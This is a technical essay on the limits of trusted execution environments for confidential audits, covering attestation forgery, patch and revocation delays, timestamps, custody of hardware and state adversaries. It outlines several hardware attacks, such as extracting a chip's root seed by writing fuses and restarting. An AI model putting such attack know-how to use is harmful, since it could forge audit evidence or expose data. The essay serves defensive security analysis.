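BadFuse then recovers the root seed. The chip stores the seed in fuses, which can change from 0 to 1 but never back. The hardware stops firmware from reading these fuses after start-up, but not from writing to them. The attacker writes a 1 to one bit of the seed, restarts the machine, and checks whether the signing key has changed. If it has, the bit was 0; otherwise it was already 1. After 256 restarts, the attacker knows the original seed. By then every bit of the seed in the chip is 1, but the attacker can use the recovered seed to sign reports on any computer.

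A second method has the same result. The attacker burns the hash of their own public key into unused fuses. The chip then accepts firmware that they have signed and labelled as version 255, and gives it the root seed.

An attacker with the root seed can sign for any version, including versions AMD has not released, so requiring a minimum version no longer protects the auditor. AMD's certificate service doesn't prevent this, because it issues a certificate for whichever chip and version someone requests. AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025) says in one place that customers may fetch certificates for future versions in advance, and in another that the service rejects versions above the latest.

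AMD received the BadFuse report on April 8, 2026, and replied on April 29 that its internal expert didn't believe any action was necessary. It reasoned that an attacker would first have to use MilanLaunchy, which relies on an already disclosed vulnerability. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026), published on May 12, calls MilanLaunchy a "legacy attack" that is not possible on modern firmware, and does not mention BadFuse.

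This response doesn't resolve the problem for an auditor. MilanLaunchy fails on a machine running modern firmware, but the host can run old firmware, steal the root seed, and then sign reports that show modern firmware.

The researchers demonstrated the attack only on Milan, and AMD's two later generations also check the decrypted firmware, which blocks MilanLaunchy. Each chip has its own seed, so an attacker can forge a chip's signature only if they have controlled that chip. A Milan certificate is still credible if nobody hostile has ever administered the chip, but this is hard to establish for a machine that has had several owners. Other researchers had already extracted the same kind of seed by 2021 by disturbing the chip's power supply, though that attack needed physical access.

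### Late patches and accepted risks

Recovery works as designed only if owners install fixes quickly and verifiers refuse machines without them. SGX.Fail's *How Stuff Gets eXposed* examines both for SGX. It reports that computer makers typically took almost two months to release BIOS updates after six major vulnerabilities were published, though some products had the fix before publication and others never got it. Genkin and Garman, in *SGX.Fail*, a talk on the same work, give a range of 37 to 329 days. Owners then had to install the updates.

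A verifier can therefore either reject many honest users or accept machines with known flaws. CyberLink, which makes the Blu-ray player PowerDVD, accepted such machines because it couldn't expect home users to update their BIOS. Researchers used the 2018 attack Foreshadow to extract attestation keys from an unpatched computer. They then ran a modified copy of PowerDVD's protected code outside SGX, and CyberLink's service sent it the keys for decrypting discs. An auditor takes the same kind of risk by accepting an "OutOfDate" result because the cloud provider promises to patch soon.

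Intel also made it possible to take this risk unknowingly, by keeping older versions of its TCB data valid for a while after a disclosure so that owners have time to patch. Beekman (2025) writes in *Act now* that the valid versions used to be at most six weeks apart. Intel extended this period to six months for a recovery in March 2024, and to twelve months for another in November 2024. Both versions had valid signatures, and a verifier relying only on Intel's root certificate could not tell which was newer. A host could therefore supply the old data and put off patching for a year without the auditor noticing.

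Beekman's company, Fortanix, reported the problem to Intel in September 2024. In April 2025, Intel began publishing a signed list of TCB evaluation data numbers, which increase with each TCB recovery. A verifier can now use this list to check that its data is recent enough, but only if its developers have added the check.

The default setting still adopts updates twelve months late. On Intel's published schedule, a verifier that uses the default in December 2026 relies on data from August 2025 and will not require the February 2026 TDX fixes until February 10, 2027. An auditor who wants to require those fixes sooner has to request the "early" data or specify the newest evaluation number, and should write that number into the audit plan.

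### Revoking a stolen key

A new minimum version does not help if someone steals the key of a fully patched machine, as Chuang and colleagues did in TEE.fail. The vendor can instead put the key's certificate on a revocation list. The researchers had built a bot that produced fake attestations with a genuine Intel key. In November 2025, Intel updated its revocation lists so that these attestations would fail, and asked verifiers to make sure their copy was dated after 2 p.m. Pacific time on November 9.

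Many verifiers don't download a new list for every check. Intel's *Infrastructure Setup* says production systems should store a copy, which expires after 30 days. A verifier that downloaded the list on November 8 could have accepted the bot's forgeries until December 8. The sample verification tool supplied with the bot contained its own old list and would have kept accepting them.

Revocation also works only for thefts the vendor knows about. The researchers in this case published what they did, but a dishonest firm would keep its stolen key secret. The revocation list doesn't distinguish between signatures made before and after the theft. If the machine that signed the purchasing certificate had its key revoked a year later, a verifier using the new list would reject the certificate even if it was genuine. The key could have been stolen long before it was revoked, so the revocation date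 is little help in dating the theft.

### The Secret Network case

Secret Network, an SGX-based blockchain that Chuang and colleagues also later attacked, is an example of how a slow recovery can affect stored data. Every computer that helps run the network holds the same master key inside an enclave. A flaw called ÆPIC Leak, or the xAPIC vulnerability, let attackers extract such keys from some Intel processors.

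| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 5, 2021 | Researchers report the flaw to Intel |
| August 9, 2022 | The flaw becomes public |
| October 1, 2022 | The SGX.Fail researchers confirm that it affects Secret and contact the developers |
| October 4, 2022 | Secret stops new computers from joining |
| November 29, 2022 | Intel's TCB recovery, brought forward from March 7, 2023 |

The SGX.Fail researchers paid less than $1 to join the network with an ordinary vulnerable computer and extracted the master key, which could decrypt every private transaction since the chain began. They proved they had it by signing a message with a key derived from it, then destroyed their copy of the master key.

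Nobody can tell whether someone else obtained the master key earlier. An attacker only had to join the network before October 4, which left an encrypted copy of the key on their disk. They could then extract the key from that copy at any time, even years later. Secret's developers estimated that 4% of the computers registered by then were potentially vulnerable, but an attacker could also have obtained a copy without registering a vulnerable machine.

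Secret used SGX only for privacy, so a stolen key didn't let anyone falsify the blockchain. An enclave audit relies on the enclave for both privacy and a correct answer, so a comparable failure could undermine both.

The purchasing enclave is safer than Secret in one respect. It erases its private key when it shuts down, so a host that recorded the encrypted log on its way in can't use a flaw discovered later to decrypt it. The host would have to exploit a flaw during the run. *Auditor-in-a-Box* seals a long-lived private key to the chip, so a host can copy the sealed key and the encrypted logs, then wait for a flaw that lets it decrypt them.

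Updating the machine does not protect those copies. Anati explains that a newer version of an SGX enclave can derive the sealing keys of older versions, so it can still open its own files after an update. An old file therefore remains readable to anyone who obtained the old key. The enclave can re-encrypt its own files with a new key, but not the copies the host has already made.

### Timestamps and stored evidence

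An independent timestamp can rule out backdating. On October 12, the auditor sends a hash of the purchasing certificate to a timestamping service that neither party controls. The service signs the hash with the date and returns it. If the firm later forges a certificate with the answer 0, it can't get an October timestamp for the forgery. *Attestable Audit* suggests a public ledger that nobody can delete from. With such a ledger, later readers also wouldn't have to trust one service's records.

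The auditor should also keep the evidence needed to check the certificate later:

- the signed report and its full certificate chain;
- the vendor's TCB data and revocation list from that day, with the evaluation number if the chip is Intel's;
- the source code, the build instructions and the agreed plan;
- the log commitment.

The timestamp should cover all of these. Otherwise, someone could later assemble old vendor data that makes a bad report appear valid. An AMD certificate alone does not solve this, because its date doesn't show when the chip signed the report. AMD creates a new certificate for each request, valid for seven years from the date of the request.

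A later reader can then check the report against both the stored data and the vendor's latest data. If it fails against the stored data, the auditor should never have accepted it. If it fails only against the latest data, the reader needs to find out what the vendor has learned since October.

A timestamp from before the disclosure rules out forgery by anyone who learned of the flaw from the disclosure, but not by someone who already knew of it. Intel had known about ÆPIC Leak for eight months when it became public, AMD had known about Fabricked for about as long, and the discoverers had known for longer. Someone else could also have found either flaw and told no one. MilanLaunchy exploits a flaw that AMD listed in a 2021 bulletin, but no one published a working attack until five years later. Anyone who developed one privately in that time could have forged certificates with genuine timestamps.

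The timestamp still greatly reduces the number of possible forgers. A firm with no published code or plans to copy would have needed to discover the flaw itself or buy the details from someone who had. Few firms would do that to hide three unapproved payments, but a state-backed company facing an arms-control inspection might.

### Grading old results

Disclosing a flaw shouldn't invalidate every earlier certificate, because flaws differ in what they let an attacker do. The table applies the three questions to the purchasing certificate when it has no timestamp.

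| What the flaw allows | Example | Forged in October? | Backdated today? | Log exposed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading an enclave's memory | Skyfall | No | No | If the host attacked during the run |
| Changing what a running program does | StackWarp | Possibly, by the host | Yes, on an unpatched machine | If the host attacked during the run |
| Signing a false measurement | Fabricked | Possibly, by the host | Yes, on an unpatched machine | If the firm sent it to an impostor, or the host attacked during the run |
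| Stealing the seed for one version | Theft at version 10 | Possibly, by whoever had the seed | Yes, for that version and older ones | If the firm sent it to an impostor |
| Stealing the root seed | BadFuse | Possibly, by whoever had the seed | Yes, for any version | If the firm sent it to an impostor |

The two "No" entries for Skyfall assume that the chip signs the answer as part of its report. They would change to "Yes" if the enclave signed answers with its own key.

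After a flaw is disclosed, the credibility of a past audit result depends on who controlled the machine and what they wanted. A firm that hosted its own audit could have used a flaw like Fabricked to report 0 unapproved payments, and it had a motive to do so, so a certificate with that result is almost worthless as evidence. A certificate reporting 3 is more credible, because a firm able to choose the number would be unlikely to choose one that showed wrongdoing. However, a firm with 300 unapproved payments might have chosen 3 because it was believable.

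The parties should agree on these grades before the audit, because afterwards each will argue for whichever interpretation suits it. They could specify in the plan that the answer remains valid if a flaw only exposes memory, but that a flaw that allows forgery suspends the certificate until someone reruns the query.

### Running the query again

Running an audit again can confirm its answer but does not show whether the first certificate was genuine. In *Attestable Audit*, a certificate from a revoked TCB version fails verification, and the remedy is to repeat the computation on a recovered machine. For the purchasing audit, the firm would upload the same log to an enclave on patched hardware, and the enclave would check the log against the September 30 commitment. The auditor has to use its own copy of that commitment, because a forger could have put any hash into the October certificate.

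If the new answer is also 3, the old one was right, even if someone forged the certificate, but an answer of 40 would mean something went wrong in October. In the supplier audit, a small change in the language model's count would be weak evidence of a problem, because the model's answers can vary between runs.

Rerunning the query takes few resources. It also needn't use any more of the query budget, as long as the program is identical and deterministic. If the auditor kept the query secret and relied on a certificate from a build enclave, that enclave may also have been running a revoked version. The build would then have to run again, and a reproducible build would give the same measurement as before.

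A firm can repeat a query only if it still has the log. Data-protection laws such as the EU's GDPR limit how long it may keep personal data, and suppliers' contracts may also require deletion. A firm that deletes the log after a year on its lawyers' advice can't repeat a query when someone discloses a flaw in the second year. A firm with something to hide could cite the same duty to justify deleting its log.

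The conflict is smaller if the firm can delete the sensitive parts of a record and keep the rest. The usual log commitment prevents this, because removing one word from a record changes its hash. The firm could instead hash the two parts separately when it writes the record:

record hash = Hash(Hash(r₁ ‖ payment fields) ‖ Hash(r₂ ‖ text))

The payment fields would be the payment number, time, amount, status and approval. The random numbers *r₁* and *r₂* prevent anyone from guessing the contents from a hash. After a year, the firm deletes the text and *r₂* but keeps the hash of the text. The enclave can still recompute every record hash, check the whole log against the September 30 commitment, and count the payments.

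This works for the purchasing audit, but the supplier audit needs the text of the conversations. The plan for such an audit should require the firm to keep the log until a set date and then delete it. After that, nobody can repeat the query, and a reader who learns of a new flaw will have only the old certificate, its timestamp and the stored evidence.

### Logs that have already leaked

Rerunning the audit can replace a doubtful result, but it can't restore the secrecy of a log that someone has already copied. Patching the flaw prevents only future theft, and revoking a key doesn't make stolen data unreadable. SGX.Fail advised users of Secret Network to reassess their risk on the assumption that their past transactions might be exposed.

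The firm probably won't know whether a theft took place, so it has to decide how much to do in case one did. It can replace the access tokens in the log, which takes little effort and makes any stolen ones useless. It can also warn suppliers to watch for fraud involving their bank accounts. If a competitor has learned its negotiated prices, the firm can't undo that, although the prices lose their value as contracts expire. Uploading a smaller amount of sensitive data leaves the firm with less to worry about after a disclosure. For the purchasing count, it could have used the same two-part hashes and left the messages out of the upload.

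## Trusting the chip maker and whoever houses the machine

Patches, timestamps and reruns all depend on the chip maker being honest, because it writes the patches, certifies the keys and announces which machines are safe. They also depend on nobody having tampered with the machine. An attestation report gives the auditor no independent evidence that either condition holds.

### Five beliefs about the vendor

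Suppose the purchasing audit runs on a single Intel server. The firm has to trust Intel before it uploads its log, and so does the auditor before accepting the answer of 3. Both rely on the same five beliefs.

| Belief | What could happen if it is false | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor's signing keys are safe | A thief signs an answer of 0, or poses as the enclave and receives the log | Almost nothing, unless a forgery comes to light |
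| The closed hardware and firmware do what the vendor claims | A hidden function exposes the log or changes the count | Any published source code, and how the chip behaves in tests |
| The vendor certifies only genuine chips and revokes stolen keys | An impostor passes every check | The published certificates and revocation lists, but not what the vendor left out |
| The vendor reports flaws promptly | The auditor accepts results from a machine the vendor knows to be broken | The delay, once outside researchers publish their own dates |
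| No government secretly compels the vendor | A state reads the log or forges the answer | Almost nothing, if the order forbids disclosure |

The vendor can forge attestations because it certifies the keys that sign them. According to *TEE Anchor*, the vendor can certify each chip's attestation key because it knows the key or the secret from which the key derives. Even a vendor that kept no such secrets could use its root key to certify a new key for a chip that doesn't exist. NVIDIA says that it fuses a private signing key into each GPU during manufacture and that the key is never exposed to software, firmware or the host. That describes the finished chip, but not who had access to the key in the factory. NVIDIA also runs a service that verifies the GPU's evidence, so an auditor who uses it depends on NVIDIA for both the signing key and the verification.

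Outsiders can test the second belief best. AMD publishes some of its firmware's source code, and Google (2023) published a security review of Intel's TDX. NVIDIA's system is harder to examine. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) found that the GPU's kernel module was the only open-source component, and its researchers had to speculate about parts they could not test experimentally. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, another study of the same system, calls it proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. Reviews like these find mistakes, but they are much less likely to find a function that someone deliberately hid in the circuits.

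Battering RAM, the $50 attack on older memory, shows how long an auditor may wait to hear of a flaw. SecurityWeek reports that researchers told Intel and AMD about it in February 2025, and that both companies published advisories only on the day the research appeared, about seven months later. Such delays are normal and usually give a vendor time to prepare a fix. Intel and AMD considered this attack out of scope, so auditors relied on affected machines for those months and then got no patch.

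### What the vendors promise

AMD and Intel both treat physical attacks such as TEE.fail as out of scope, so a vendor can keep all its promises and still leave the purchasing audit exposed to someone with physical access to the machine.

Intel (2026) describes in more detail what its memory protection should achieve. Servers with TDX have a default protection mode and, on some processors, a stronger one called cryptographic integrity.

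| Protection | Against software | Against physical attack, default mode | Against physical attack, stronger mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping data secret | Yes | Partial | Partial |
| Detecting changed data | Yes | No | Partial |
| Detecting old data put back | Yes | No | No |

"Partial" secrecy means protection from an attacker who sees each piece of ciphertext only once, for example by removing the memory from a machine. It does not stop dictionary attacks by someone who watches the ciphertext change. Intel suggests that software mix fresh random values into sensitive data at every write, which takes extra storage. Adding a random value just once makes the dictionary larger but does not prevent the attack.

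The stronger mode stores a check value of about 28 bits with every 64 bytes of memory. The processor computes it from the ciphertext, the address, a secret key and a mark showing whether the data belongs to an enclave. If someone alters the data, the check will almost certainly fail. But the calculation includes nothing that changes over time, so an attacker can restore old data with its old check value and pass the check. DDRop can therefore forge a measurement even in this mode.

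NVIDIA's position is less consistent. Its white paper on the H100 lists "basic physical attacks" as in scope and only "sophisticated" ones as out of scope. It also states the goal of preventing devices on the PCIe connection or the memory wires from leaking data. The GPU protects its own connection well. It changes an input to the encryption with every message, so identical messages look different when encrypted, and both ends count messages, so a repeated one fails. However, NVIDIA's goal also depends on the host's memory being protected, which the paper leaves to the CPU vendors, and they don't promise to resist a device on the memory wires.

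Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) says that none of the three companies states its exclusions prominently and that many users describe the protection wrongly. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) argues that enclaves are supposed to guard against precisely this kind of physical access. This is a fair criticism of the claim that a customer need not trust the cloud provider at all.

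Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google, calls it a bad idea to remove the host from the list of trusted parties. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, quotes her on this. She sees the technology's purpose as making it too expensive to force a provider to disclose customers' data. On that view, an enclave limits what most of a cloud's staff can do, and the provider still needs guards and locks to stop the remaining staff.

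### What a report doesn't show about custody

The Ritual engineer separates three things that people often confuse: isolation of the running program, measurement of it, and custody, meaning who controls the hardware and whether anyone could have tampered with it. CPU vendors provide the first two. The engineer points out that anyone can download Google's published firmware for its confidential machines and run it at home on a genuine Intel chip. The resulting report looks just like one from Google's data centre, because nothing in it carries Google's signature.

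Large providers protect their machines. Google's data centres have armed guards, biometric checks, constant surveillance and six layers of physical access control. Installing a device on a server there would involve several people, any of whom might report it. But a provider could interfere less noticeably through software. It supplies the firmware that starts the virtual machine, along with configuration tables containing small programs that the machine's operating system will run. Researchers have used malicious tables to read and write an enclave's private memory. According to the same post, Google published no signed reference values for these tables, so customers could not check that the tables they received were the ones Google intended.

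Reports from other clouds do identify whose machine produced them, but customers have to place more trust in the cloud provider. Microsoft's Azure supplies a certificate that leads back to Microsoft, but on TDX machines the chip measures Microsoft's software layer, and that layer attests to the customer's system. Amazon's Nitro, which Schnabl and colleagues used for Attestable Audits, provides a single signature from Amazon and lacks the kind of memory encryption that Intel and AMD offer, so its customers trust Amazon for everything.

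### Where to run the purchasing audit

The best place for the machine depends on who might cheat.

| Location | Main danger to the answer | Main danger to the log | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm's own server | The firm can open the machine and change its start-up software | Little, since the firm already has the log | Auditor's seals and cameras, fitted before the machine arrives |
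| A cloud the firm chooses | The firm picks a provider it owns or can influence | The provider's staff | A list of providers the auditor accepts |
| A cloud the auditor chooses | The provider's staff, if the firm can bribe them | The auditor picks a provider it can influence or compel | A veto for the firm |
| A neutral site with seals and cameras | Whoever supplied or guards the machine | The same people | A purchase the supplier can't connect with the audit, and inspection by both parties |

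Renting a machine from a respectable cloud provider isn't enough if the firm is the one renting it, because some providers rent out whole servers and let the customer install the hypervisor. The firm could then carry out software attacks like Fabricked remotely, without physical access to the chips, if the server also let it change the start-up software, as those attacks require. The plan should require a virtual machine on a server that the provider manages, and an account that the firm does not control alone.

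A neutral site gives the parties the most control but takes the most work. In a forum discussion called *SGX threat models*, one participant recommends accepting only listed chips that were bought new and fairly anonymously and have never run arbitrary code. This would reduce the risk that someone had extracted a key before the audit, and it would exclude any machine that had been part of a cloud. Another participant prefers certified data centres because physical access allows the most severe attacks. The first approach can work for two parties who are able to buy a machine and watch it themselves, while a certified data centre can suit parties who lack the staff and time to do that.

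*Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) describes a middle course in which an outside body certifies the site, and equipment there detects intrusion. It gives Apple as an example. Cameras have to cover the machine continuously. A seal checked once a quarter might reveal that someone opened the case, but the parties would then have to discard every result since the last check.

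For an ordinary purchasing dispute, a large cloud that both sides accept is probably the most sensible choice, because neither side can easily reach the hardware. The auditor then needs evidence that the certificate came from that cloud.

### Tying a chip to a data centre

Several schemes provide this evidence. In most of them, the organisation that houses a machine signs a statement containing the chip's identifier, and the auditor compares that identifier with the one in the attestation evidence.

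AMD lets the machines of cloud providers registered with it sign reports with a key whose certificate names the provider. Intel's version, the Platform Ownership Endorsement (POE), is open to any owner of Intel machines. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) specifies a signed file that binds one machine's identifier to a named owner, and Intel has released tools to create and check it. The signer need not be the owner, so an auditor has to decide which signers to accept. *TEE Anchor* uses ordinary certificates for Intel, AMD and Arm chips and adds about 5 milliseconds to a check. It also lets an organisation revoke a machine without waiting for the chip's vendor.

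These schemes would defeat a firm that bought its own server, stole the key from its chip and claimed the certificate came from the cloud. The vendor's certificate ties the key to that chip, which isn't on the cloud's list.

A list of chips says nothing about the software around the enclave. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, add a trusted platform module (TPM), a type of security chip. Their design, Data Center Execution Assurance, works as follows:

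1. The cloud provider certifies that a particular TPM is in its data centre.
2. When the server starts, the TPM records hashes of the host's software. The server locks a signing key so that it works only with the expected software.
3. The enclave puts a hash of that signing key's public half into its own attestation report.
4. The auditor sends a nonce and receives two signed statements, one from the processor and one made with the locked key. Both contain measurements of the enclave's software, and these have to match.

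The third step blocks what the researchers call a mix-and-match attack, in which an attacker runs the enclave on a machine at home and forwards the TPM requests to a legitimate server in the cloud. They built the system on Intel servers rented from Google. It doesn't yet work on AMD's chips, which don't keep the running record of measurements it needs. If the TPM part fails, the auditor has only ordinary attestation.

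The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a separate group with a similar name, sends people to inspect machines in person. Its members confirm which chip is at which site and record the match in a shared registry after a majority vote. This suits participants who trust no single company, but someone has to visit every machine.

*Mind the Gap* (Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, 2026) describes a weakness that all of these schemes share. A dishonest operator can carry an endorsed machine out of the data centre, and the machine will keep passing the check until the endorsement expires or someone updates the records. An Intel endorsement lasts five years by default, and the specification has no way to revoke an individual endorsement. An owner who sells a machine should reset it, which gives it a new identifier and makes the old endorsement useless, but a thief would have no reason to do so. For a quarterly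 audit, the plan could require an endorsement less than three months old.

### Repeating the query on two vendors' machines

The parties can avoid relying on one vendor by running the purchasing query on both an Intel machine and an AMD machine, and accepting the answer only if both certificates show the same number. The firm would then have to compromise both machines to change the 3 to a 0. But each machine needs the whole log, so a thief could read the log by compromising only one.

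If *p* and *q* are the chances that an attacker can defeat the Intel and AMD machines, and the two are independent, then

chance of a forged answer = p × q

chance of a stolen log = 1 − (1 − p) × (1 − q)

If each machine has an independent 5% chance of being compromised (an invented figure), adding the second machine helps the auditor by cutting the chance of a forgery from 5% to 0.25%. It also hurts the firm, because the chance of a theft rises from 5% to 9.75%.

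The real gain would be smaller because the two chances are not independent. Both vendors' servers use memory encryption that accepts old data. One corrupt technician could also reach both machines if they were in the same building, so they should have different hosts as well as different chips. A mistake in the counting program would give the same wrong answer on both. In the supplier audit, where a language model reads the log, both machines would probably also contain NVIDIA GPUs.

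If one certificate reports 3 and the other 0, the auditor knows that something is wrong but not which machine is wrong. A third machine could settle the disagreement, but each additional machine gives another host the power to block the audit by refusing to run it, so the plan also has to cover missing certificates.

The firm can limit its extra exposure by leaving the messages out of both uploads. Alternatively, the auditor could repeat the audit in one quarter out of four, chosen at random after the first certificate arrives. A firm able to forge only Intel's signature would have a 25% chance of being caught each time. Secure multi-party computation could instead split the log so that neither machine held all of it. The Ritual engineer's post mentions this option, along with its slower speed and heavier network traffic.

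### Hardware that needs less trust

Better memory protection would prevent the cheapest physical attacks. *TEE Anchor* considers such a hardware fix unrealistic as of 2026, noting that the personal-computer version of SGX resisted these attacks but Intel discontinued it, partly because of its performance. That version had other serious flaws, so going back to it would not help.

The performance problem comes from protecting very large memories, but a simple audit needs little memory. To match payments with approvals, the purchasing audit sorts 1,048,576 entries of 64 bytes each. These occupy 67 megabytes, well under the 512 megabytes that older SGX could protect. A small processor with full freshness checks could run this audit, though not a large language model, if a vendor saw enough demand to make one.

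Open hardware addresses a different problem, the vendor's secret knowledge of the keys. The Trustless TEE Initiative, a research effort described in the same post, aims for chips that anyone can inspect. Part of this research concerns physical unclonable functions, circuits that regenerate a key from tiny variations in the silicon whenever the chip needs it. The chip stores no key that a factory could copy, and probing the circuit tends to destroy the variations. The research also covers ways to image a finished chip without damaging it, so that a buyer can compare it with the published design.

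The signing chip alone is a four-year programme, and a complete enclave processor still needs a feasibility study. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach contrast this with Apple's approach, in which one company controls manufacturing, installation and operation. That leaves fewer gaps between suppliers, but outsiders can't verify it independently, so it is a poor model for two parties who distrust each other.

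### The case for accepting the vendor

Every practical audit relies on somebody. Accountants hired to read the firm's purchasing log would see 1,000,000 records of prices, bank details and negotiations, and they could make mistakes, take a bribe or lose a laptop. An enclave applies the same rule to every record and outputs one number for the auditor.

The firm has also already trusted a chip maker, since its purchasing agent probably wrote the log on Intel or AMD servers, outside any enclave. If either company had a hidden way into its processors, it could have used it before the audit. Neither has any obvious reason to care about three unapproved payments. Rezabek and colleagues similarly argue that cloud providers would lose far more in reputation and future business than they could gain by attacking a customer's machine.

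Human auditors still have some advantages. They can notice that an approval system was down, ask for an explanation and follow up a suspicion that nobody wrote into a query. They also have names and professional licences, and may leave evidence when they cheat, whereas someone who steals a chip's key can forge certificates without leaving a trace the auditor could find.

A zero-knowledge proof is the alternative that avoids trusting hardware. The firm would run the counting program on its own machine and produce a mathematical proof that the program, applied to the log behind the September 30 commitment, gives 3. The auditor could check the proof without seeing the log, and no chip maker or cloud provider could forge it.

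Producing such a proof takes far more computation than running the program. Suppose it takes 100,000 times as long, an invented but plausible figure for general programs. If hashing and counting the purchasing log takes two seconds, the proof would take a little over two days on one machine, which is fast enough for a quarterly audit. The supplier audit takes about 74 minutes on eight GPUs, so its proof would take 14 years at the same ratio. Specialised methods can be much faster, but the gap in proving time explains why enclaves are attractive for language models and less clearly so for simple counts.

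A proof also requires the firm to know the query, because the firm runs it. An auditor who wants to keep the $10,000 threshold secret would still need an enclave or some other protected computation. A proof cannot detect payments that never reached the log.

### When a state is the adversary

The argument from reputation fails if a government can give secret orders to the chip vendor and the cloud provider. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American companies, as are the three largest cloud providers. Suppose the firm is a Chinese state company and the auditor is an American agency checking compliance with an arms-control agreement. The firm would be sending its log to hardware made and hosted by companies under the jurisdiction of the auditor's own government.

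The Ritual engineer's post suggests, admittedly as speculation, that the US government could use a national security letter to make a CPU vendor disclose its chips' keys. These letters demand records and can forbid the recipient to mention the demand. The government issued more than 11,000 in 2023. They cover limited records, such as an account holder's details, so obtaining keys would probably take a different kind of order. But the risk doesn't depend on which kind of order is used, and an intelligence service might also steal the keys.

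According to the post, a state needs help from both the vendor and the cloud to defeat an enclave. That is roughly right for reading the log. The state could use the vendor's keys to sign a report for a false enclave, and the cloud's help to put that enclave between the firm and the real one. But forging an answer can require only the vendor's keys. A state that wanted to protect its own company from a foreign auditor could use them to sign a certificate reporting 0 and present it without involving any cloud.

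Schemes that tie chips to data centres do little against a state adversary, because the state can compel whoever signs the list linking them. Rezabek and colleagues exclude malicious microcode and a compromised supply chain from their threat model, and they assume that the cloud provider will not physically attack its own machines.

Two rival states could each supply a machine built from chips it trusts and accept an answer only if both machines produce it. Forging an answer would then require the states to cooperate, or one to compromise the other's hardware. A leak from either machine would still expose the data, so the states could use cryptographic proofs for simple counts and put into the enclaves only data that each would tolerate the other reading.
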